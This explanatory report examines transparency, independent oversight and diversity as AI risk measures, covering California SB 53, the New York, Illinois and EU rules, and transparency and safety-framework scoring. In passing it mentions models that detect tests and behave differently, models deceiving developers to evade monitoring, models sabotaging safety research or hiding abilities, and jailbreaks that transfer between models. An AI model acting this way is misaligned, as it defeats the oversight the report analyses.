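# Transparency, independent oversight and diversity in AI development: how they are meant to reduce risk and what the evidence shows

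## What are the three measures, and which risks are they meant to reduce?

Researchers, campaigners and governments often propose transparency, independent oversight and diversity as ways to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Transparency means that the organisations building AI disclose what they know about it to the public, a government or chosen experts. Independent oversight means that people whom those organisations do not control examine their models and conduct. Diversity can mean variety among the people who work at an AI company, or the existence of many different companies rather than a few.

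### Frontier models and their developers

Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts step by step while it processes huge quantities of text, images and other data. A trained model can write software, answer medical questions or summarise a contract, and many other companies build products on it. In March 2025 the developers, meaning the organisations that train these models, included Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Few others can afford to join them, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a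 scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, estimates that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

A law needs a more precise threshold than "most capable". *California SB 53* (2025), a state statute on frontier models, sets it at 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting the original training run and any later retraining. Developers above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer to define the frontier as every model within a year of the best on a broad set of tests, because capability is more closely related to danger than computing power is. A practical advantage of counting operations is that developers can do it before training starts. But developers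 now also improve their models by giving them more computing time to answer, and Bengio and colleagues warn in the safety report that this may undermine thresholds based only on training.

### Catastrophic and societal risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage, for example from a model that gives a terrorist group expert-level help in making and releasing a pathogen. California's law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers only cases where the model does certain things. These include helping with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons and evading the control of its developer or user. The law also covers a model that, with no meaningful human supervision, carries out a cyberattack or does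 something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Societal risk is the risk of harm spread across many people or institutions, such as discrimination or concentrated power. In *Discriminating Systems*, West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) cite sentencing software that discriminates against black defendants. This harm builds up over many decisions, none of which is a disaster on its own, so California's definition, which requires a single incident, excludes it. Narrow scoring tools can cause this kind of harm, as well as frontier models.

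Some researchers group the two kinds of risk together. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues class social injustice, mass manipulation and the loss of human control over AI as "societal-scale risks". They argue that present and future harms often share mechanisms and solutions. That is plausible for institutions, since one regulator can take in reports of both, but the claim is much weaker for evidence. A bias audit that makes a hiring tool fairer does not show whether a laboratory test would catch a model that can help build a weapon. The literature has begun to separate the two kinds of risk: the 2026 safety report leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced models.

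### The problem behind each measure

The case for transparency starts with what only developers know: which data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on the company's own tests. Bengio and colleagues call this an information asymmetry. In their safety report, they cite research showing that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats, so knowing what the data contained would help an official judge the danger. Almost no one can afford to repeat a developer's experiments, as a sceptic could in most sciences, and the leading companies also keep internal systems that are more capable than anything the public can use. There are good reasons for some of the secrecy, including protecting intellectual property and keeping the models secure.

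Independent oversight is meant to address the problem that a developer decides whether its own model is safe enough to release and earns money if the answer is yes. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a structural conflict of interest, in which safety teams come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Competition adds to the pressure because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and because much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people other than the company and its customers. These problems can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. Members of a close team also tend to keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away, which psychologists call groupthink.

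Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would not fully solve this, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Readers of a company's own report would still be trusting the company to assess itself. Brundage and colleagues propose an alternative borrowed from financial auditing, in which outsiders see the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. This is difficult to arrange because the outsiders usually have the credibility that insiders lack but not the access.

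An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, while an audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. Suppose a developer has promised to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a set threshold. To evaluate the model, testers put questions to it and score the answers. An auditor would check whether the company tested the same version it later released, who saw the score, whether anyone moved the threshold, and how well the company guards the weights against theft. A model can do well in the evaluation while its developer fails the audit. Usage varies, though. Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to any measurement of models or of the companies behind them, and in the safety report, audits include a company's internal reviews. An evaluation or audit is independent only if people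 outside the developer's control carry it out.

Staff diversity is meant to reduce the risk that developers overlook failures in their systems. People with similar backgrounds and training may overlook the same failures, and a team whose members have never had trouble with face recognition may not think to check whether it works on darker skin. West and colleagues, who wrote for the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, call discrimination in the workforce and bias in AI systems "two versions of the same problem". They argue that the industry's products fail the same groups that it shuts out of its workforce, and that a company cannot fix one problem without the other. Women, for example, made up 10 percent of AI research staff at Google and 15 percent at Facebook. Their review of existing research shows that the two patterns occur together, but not that a company that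 changes its hiring will go on to build a fairer system.

The argument for diversity is also about discrimination. It has less support when applied to catastrophic risk. The safety report says that risk assessments are "often considered" more likely to identify risks when they include people from several disciplines and from affected communities, but this is an opinion rather than a measurement. The report also says that the composition of a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, can significantly influence what the team finds.

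Plurality of developers concerns how many separate organisations build advanced AI, and how different they are. One worry is concentrated power. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *Science* paper that AI in the hands of a few powerful actors could entrench global inequality or make pervasive surveillance easier. Another worry is that a technical fault in one model can spread through many sectors at once, because a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education. Adding developers does not necessarily fix this, since models that different companies built separately seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses. Mistakes that models share in this way are usually called correlated errors.

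Diversity can mean varied staff within a company or a larger number of developers, and an industry can have one without the other. If there were only one developer, it would be a single point of failure however varied its staff. A dozen developers might still miss the same things if they all recruited from the same few universities. A company can change its own hiring, but the number of companies depends on capital, computing power and competition policy. Having more developers may also intensify competition, and so add to the pressure to release early that makes outside oversight necessary.

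### Where the proposals came from

Two documents from April 2019 contain all three ideas in some form. One is *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission. It sets out seven requirements for AI systems, including transparency, human oversight (paired with human agency) and diversity (grouped with fairness and non-discrimination). The other four cover technical safety, the handling of personal data, accountability, and the good of society and the environment.

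The guidelines use terms similar to those in today's debate, but with somewhat different meanings. In the guidelines, "human oversight" means control over a system by the people who use it or are responsible for it, such as a person who approves each decision or who can step in and stop the machine. The EU's AI Act makes the same idea law. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them while they are running. A doctor who can overrule a diagnostic program has this kind of oversight without knowing how the company that made the program tests its products or treats internal warnings. Outside examination of a company is closer to what the guidelines call accountability, which includes the possibility of auditing algorithms, data and design processes. Even for accountability, the practical tool that the group produced in 2020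 was a self-assessment checklist.

"Transparency" in the guidelines is also mainly about the individual. It means being able to trace how a system reached a result, explaining decisions to the people they affect, and telling people when they are dealing with a machine. "Diversity" mainly means avoiding unfair bias, making systems accessible to people with disabilities, and involving the people affected by the systems.

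*Discriminating Systems* is closer to the current meaning of the terms. It makes twelve recommendations, all meant to reduce discrimination. Eight concern the workplace, including publishing pay by race and gender and recruiting beyond elite universities. The other four concern AI systems, and are to track publicly where organisations use AI, run trials before release, audit systems independently, and first decide whether some systems should exist at all.

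By the time of the *Science* paper, disclosure and inspection were also being proposed as ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Its 25 authors, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, want regulators to require incident reports, whistleblower protection and the registration of key facts about frontier models. They also want developers to admit external auditors on site from the start of a model's development and let them look inside the model and train it further, which can bring out abilities that an ordinary user would never see. The paper gives diversity much less attention, treating it as a research problem of how to reduce bias and reflect the values of the many populations that AI will affect, and makes no recommendation about whom developers should hire.

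### When a measure reduces risk

Disclosure and inspection reduce risk through what people do with the information, since neither removes a dangerous capability from a model by itself. Someone has to produce the information, it has to reach a person who can act on it, and that person has to act.

The test is a simplified version of an idea from research on disclosure in other fields. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed eighteen disclosure policies in the United States and elsewhere, of the same type as nutrition labels and school report cards, and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people meant to use it. A chapter of the book, *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, refers to an "action cycle", in which users notice and understand new information and change what they do, and the organisation that disclosed it then responds.

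In the earlier example of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, there is nothing to disclose if nobody tests for that ability, if the test is poor, or if the model behaves differently because it detects signs of a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this last problem is increasingly common. Even a good test achieves little if the result stays in an internal file or appears in a long technical document that no official reads. A reader who understands the result may also have no power to act on it.

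*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a government body needs in order to use such reports: the ability to keep sensitive information secure, the technical competence to draw conclusions from it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. Few recipients have all four. A university researcher may be competent and independent but have no authority, while a ministry that has the authority may hesitate to use it because governments increasingly see AI development as economically and strategically important.

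Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer that expects an outside review may invest in safeguards earlier, so a measure can sometimes reduce risk before the review takes place. This too depends on somebody being able to act on the findings, because a company that expects no consequences has little reason to prepare.

The measures address different parts of the test. Transparency mostly gets existing information to more people. Outside inspectors can also produce information that the developer would never have looked for, and a more varied staff might do the same from within if a manager listens. Having several developers fits the test only partly. Customers who can compare companies may reward the more careful one, which depends on what they know. But advocates also expect that one company's failure would not become everyone's, and that benefit does not require information to reach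 anybody.

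## How is disclosure supposed to make AI safer, and what does the law require?

Customers, investors, outside researchers, government officials and a developer's own managers might all act on what the developer discloses. They need different information, so a disclosure law that serves one group may do little for another.

### How disclosure could reduce risk

If buyers can see which developer tests its models more carefully, some will prefer that developer, and its rivals will have a reason to catch up. Bommasani and colleagues call this a "race to the top". They add that a developer that publishes its safety practices and lets outsiders verify them may face fewer lawsuits. This competition works best when the buyer would suffer from a failure. A hospital that buys software to read scans will want to know how often it misses a tumour. But a company that uses a frontier model to write advertising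 copy loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger make a pathogen. Many people also use AI applications without knowing who developed the underlying model. Investors have a stronger interest in avoiding a disaster because it could ruin the developer, but they also profit from an early release.

Outside researchers can find mistakes that the developer missed. If a company publishes how it tested a model, a biologist may notice that the questions were too easy, or that the results do not support the conclusion. One company's disclosure can also protect its rivals' customers. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) written for one language model often work on many others. They also note that developers can disclose only what they know, and do not fully understand their own models.

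Governments can use the disclosed information when they buy AI, enforce existing law and write new law. An official who knows what developers already do can judge whether a new rule is necessary. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement California's law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that regulates too early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law lets a government act early while it learns what to do next, but it offers much less protection against a disaster that happens before the next law.

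Disclosure can also make a company's safety promises legally enforceable. Without a law, a company that publishes a safety plan and then ignores it risks little more than embarrassment. If the law penalises companies for breaking their own plans, a state's lawyers only have to show that the company broke its plan, not that its model was dangerous. That is much easier for an office with few AI specialists to prove.

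Having to write a plan may change what a company plans to do, because someone must decide, before the test results arrive, which results would be alarming and who could delay the launch. Managers then have less room to explain away a bad result. But penalties for breaking a plan can weaken it, because a company's lawyers may advise it to promise as little as possible. For example, it could promise only to "consider appropriate safeguards", which is almost impossible to violate.

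### The argument for "trust but verify"

California's law grew out of SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do instead. Their group published the California report in June 2025 and summarised its approach as "trust but verify".

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the government should rely on AI developers' expertise, because the science of testing models is too immature for legislators to prescribe the right tests and developers understand their own models better than officials do. But companies have a reason to play down the dangers of products they profit from, so the researchers also want independent evaluations, protection for staff who report problems, and a system for reporting incidents.

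Much of their evidence for the second half comes from the tobacco and oil industries. By the mid-1950s, strong studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and cigarette makers had confirmed the harm in their own research. The companies funded public statements that stressed uncertainty, and later lobbied successfully to keep the warning on packets to a single line. Decades of lawsuits eventually revealed what they had known. A 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. In the oil industry, a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative.

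Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives. The cases do show that companies can hide or distort what they know for decades, but it is less clear that a disclosure law would have prevented the harm. Much of the evidence against smoking was already public, including a 1964 report by the US Surgeon General. This is why Bommasani and colleagues call transparency necessary but insufficient. Their examples of successful regulation are pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, and in all of them the government did more than require disclosure. California's building code, for example, limits the height of each step to 7.5 inches. These examples are good evidence that an industry can thrive under regulation, but weaker evidence for regulation by disclosure.

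The report recommends more openness about the sources of training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and how people use the models afterwards. It generally favours public disclosure, because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm and governments have limited staff.

### What California requires

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, three months after the report. Staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier draft as a "light-touch" bill meant to carry out the report's recommendations. The law covers safety, security and testing, but includes little about training data, which a separate state law covers, or about how people use the models.

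A large frontier developer must first publish a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. It can change or even weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

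The law does not set a standard for how safe a developer's approach must be. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. This part of the "trust but verify" approach relies on trusting developers, and it largely preserves their incentive to write a vague framework.

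Developers must also publish a transparency report by the day they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller frontier developer only has to list its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and the languages and types of output the model supports. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

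Developers do not have to produce a transparency report until they make a model available to others, and they may use their most capable models internally for months before the public sees them. Large frontier developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

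All frontier developers have to report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
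- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can cover a near miss. If a criminal group stole a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the theft would not by itself be a reportable incident, even though that is when a warning would be most useful. Bommasani and colleagues, however, warn that reporting systems in other fields have sometimes overwhelmed officials with trivial reports, and recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and revising it as reports come in. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers, but not of its definition of an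 incident.

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have reporting duties but face no fine for ignoring them.

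### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have copied most of this design, often word for word. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect on January 1, 2027, but the Illinois act does not require developers to publish a safety framework until 2028. The European Union's rules have a different origin and structure.

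| Law | When an incident report is due | Who receives it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
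| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | European AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York and Illinois also have California's 24-hour rule for emergencies. Their ordinary deadline is shorter than California's, and it runs from when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. This starting point makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by continuing to investigate.

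The states also have smaller differences in what developers must write. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. New York's wording may give its attorney general a better case against a vague framework. Illinois wants the risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that outsiders can check claims more easily. New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a statement of who owns them and to share the cost of running the oversight system. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an annual outside audit.

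Lawyers disagree about how much these differences matter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers release the same models across the country. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an "emerging patchwork". For disclosure, "national standard" seems more accurate, because a company can follow the strictest version of each duty, such as the 72-hour deadline, everywhere.

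In the EU, the AI Act sets binding duties, and a code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet them. The European Commission's AI Office published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign the code.

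Signatories have to send the AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" before they put a model on the market. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report covers the model's characteristics and how the developer assessed and reduced its systemic risks, the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The American laws let a company publish its transparency report when it releases the model, which leaves officials no time to respond before the public has it. The EU also relies more on confidential disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues note that the Act requires a public summary of training data but sends much of the risk information to governments and to companies that build on the model.

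The code's incident rules are broader than the American ones. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The stolen weights in the earlier example would probably qualify as a cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was hurt. Reports must also contain more than in the US, including the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and how the developer corrected the problem (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Updates are due every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, whereas in California a later update is optional. The American definitions are more exact, though. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticises the code for leaving the criteria for a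 reportable incident unclear, which gives companies some leeway to decide that an event does not count.

### What it costs to break the rules

Suppose a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large frontier developer, is deciding whether to hide an incident. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of its revenue. If the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine is $100,000. For a later violation in New York or Illinois, the same calculation gives $300,000. The maximum fines do not rise with revenue, so $1 million is 0.01 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year.

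The EU's maximum fine grows with a company's turnover. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, a company of that size faces an expected fine of at most €1.5 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million and, at the same chance of detection, an expected fine of at most €30 million.

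The 10 percent is an assumption, and all of these figures use the maximum fine, which a court or regulator may not impose. The American fines are per violation, so a company that hides an incident and then makes false statements about it could pay more than once. It may also lose customers, and the publicity may lead to private lawsuits or stricter laws, but these consequences, like the fines, depend on someone finding out. The state fines alone are unlikely to deter a large company that expects to gain millions by staying silent.

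### Security and trade secrets

The strongest objection to disclosure is that it can cause harm. A detailed account of how a model assisted with a biological weapon might help someone build one, and a description of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. Developers also worry that competitors will copy methods that were expensive to discover. In the United States, a law that compels a company to publish something may also violate its constitutional right to free speech. Courts have been more willing to uphold such laws when the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is not excessive. A model's release date is clearly factual and uncontroversial, but a company might argue that its assessment of a catastrophic risk is partly opinion.

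Bommasani and colleagues reply that the AI industry is still so secretive that it could disclose much more with little downside. A developer can describe a risk in general terms without explaining how to exploit it, especially if other models are already known to have it. Disclosing what competitors already know gives little away, and companies already produce many of the documents for their own use. This argument is persuasive for much basic information, such as whether a company tested for a certain danger at all. It is less helpful when an expert needs details to judge the company's conclusion and an attacker could use the same details.

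The state laws let the developer initially decide what to redact. An attorney general who suspects a company of using "trade secrets" as a pretext to hide an embarrassing result could argue that the published document does not comply with the law. But California's law does not require the company to send the state an unredacted version, so the attorney general may have little evidence beyond the company's own description of what it removed.

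Another answer to the objection is to give sensitive information only to the government. All three state laws do this for incident reports and for summaries of risks from internal use. These documents are exempt from public records laws, and the agencies must restrict which officials can see the internal-use summaries. The public will get anonymised, aggregated information about incidents in annual reports, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. In a year with only one or two incidents, a report may not be able to include much without identifying the company.

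Confidential disclosure protects secrets only if the agency can keep them. To reduce risk, the agency needs the expertise, authority and independence that Kolt and colleagues describe. Confidentiality also keeps information from journalists and researchers who might notice a problem that officials miss. If an agency reads an alarming report and does nothing, outsiders may never learn that there was a reason to act.

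AI companies can report a problem to a government and announce only part of it publicly. Anthropic and OpenAI did this after each separately found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, then published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on December 5, 2026. In it, they named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies also moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

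Publishing the methods could have let criminals or hostile states attack systems before their owners had replaced the vulnerable cryptography. The announcement still gave other organisations a reason to switch sooner. Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, so they did not have to rely on the companies' claims alone (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, The Record, December 2026). But a bank or hospital cannot tell from the statement which of its systems to fix first, and independent cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are. The discovery also does not appear to fit any of California's four kinds of critical safety incident, so a company that found a similar weakness and kept quiet might not have broken the state's reporting rule.

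## How much do AI developers disclose?

California's law took effect only in January 2026, so most of the evidence on disclosure concerns what developers chose to publish. Researchers usually measure disclosure by writing a checklist and comparing each company's documents with it, so the results depend heavily on the checklist.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and other universities have scored companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, a category that includes frontier models and many smaller general-purpose ones. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards;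 and 36 concern what happens after release, such as how many people use it and how the company handles misuse. Each indicator is worth one point, so a company earns as much for stating how much water it used in training as for publishing the results of its risk tests.

The researchers asked 23 companies to report on each indicator, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers compiled the reports themselves from public documents. Two people scored each answer independently and discussed the 11 percent of cases where they disagreed. Each company then saw its scores and could correct mistakes or disclose more, which added almost 10 points on average.

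The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, each scored 14. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral, a French developer, from 55 to 18. The researchers had not published a 2026 edition by late July.

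Part of the fall came from changes to the indicators. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the abilities it had specifically targeted in the later stages of training. The group of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all scored for the first time, averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

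The new indicators do not fully explain the lower scores, since Amazon lost only 2 points under them and Google 6, while Meta lost 29. Some companies also stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM).

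Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how their models are used. They earned 15 percent of the available points for basic properties of the data (such as its size and languages), 25 percent for usage and 26 percent for computing power. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies withhold information about data because of copyright lawsuits, and about computing power because it gives them a competitive advantage. But IBM earned every point for what went into its model, so secrecy is partly a choice. Disclosure may be easier for IBM, which estimates that one of its Granite 3 models cost about $10 million to build, far less than a frontier model.

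The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that no major developer had done so by early 2026, more than six months after officials issued a template, although many had released updated models.

The points for risk and safeguards matter more for safety, though they cover societal as well as catastrophic risk. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its ability tests. A model trained on a question may answer it from memory.

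A company's total can hide these differences. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for what goes into a model, but 4 of the 5 points for safeguards, the same as IBM. Someone worried about catastrophic risk would learn more from the safeguards score than from the total.

### Grading promises and safety frameworks

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including to let outsiders attack their models in search of weaknesses and to protect unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what 16 companies had published before the end of 2024 for evidence that each had done what it promised. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which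 had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and a score of zero for 11 of the 16. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, because it had promised to protect the weights but not to publish how. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures against theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. Some of the earlier zeros may therefore have reflected a lack of disclosure rather than weak security. This also suggests that publishing scores can get companies to disclose more.

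AI companies make more detailed promises in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of these frameworks for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave lower marks to a company that "may" do something than to one that "will". The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24 percent.

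The standard comes from industries with decades of practice, so low scores are unsurprising. But a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. None committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already considered.

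The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. The table compares some of the grades with the framework scores from Stelling and colleagues. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping much more capable AI under control.

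| Company | Framework score, 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 16% | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | D- | F |
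| Mistral | No framework | F | D- | F |

The panel graded every company higher on sharing information than on existential safety, so in its judgement a company can be open about AI without having a good plan for controlling it. These grades are opinions, and each expert could weigh the indicators differently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. One of the experts founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

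The panel also criticised companies for going back on earlier promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits.

Readers may not notice when companies change their safety frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what had changed. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. When a company published an account of a revision, it failed to identify 64 percent of the significant changes, including additions. The figure falls to 30 percent if a vague mention of the topic is enough.

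An earlier version of Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of what would count. The new version mentioned only "historical rates", which is much harder to test, but the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". In their accounts of the changes, companies failed to identify 70 percent of the commitments they had weakened, compared with 52 percent of those they had strengthened.

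California's law requires a company to justify a significant change to its framework, but not to list what it changed. Zhu found that companies' accounts of their revisions left out 60 percent of changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had. Zhu used language models to help classify the changes, and no second person classified them independently, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

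### The first alleged breach of SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. In the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company said it was treating a model as "High" in cybersecurity capability for the first time. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework and therefore SB 53. The framework requires extra safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

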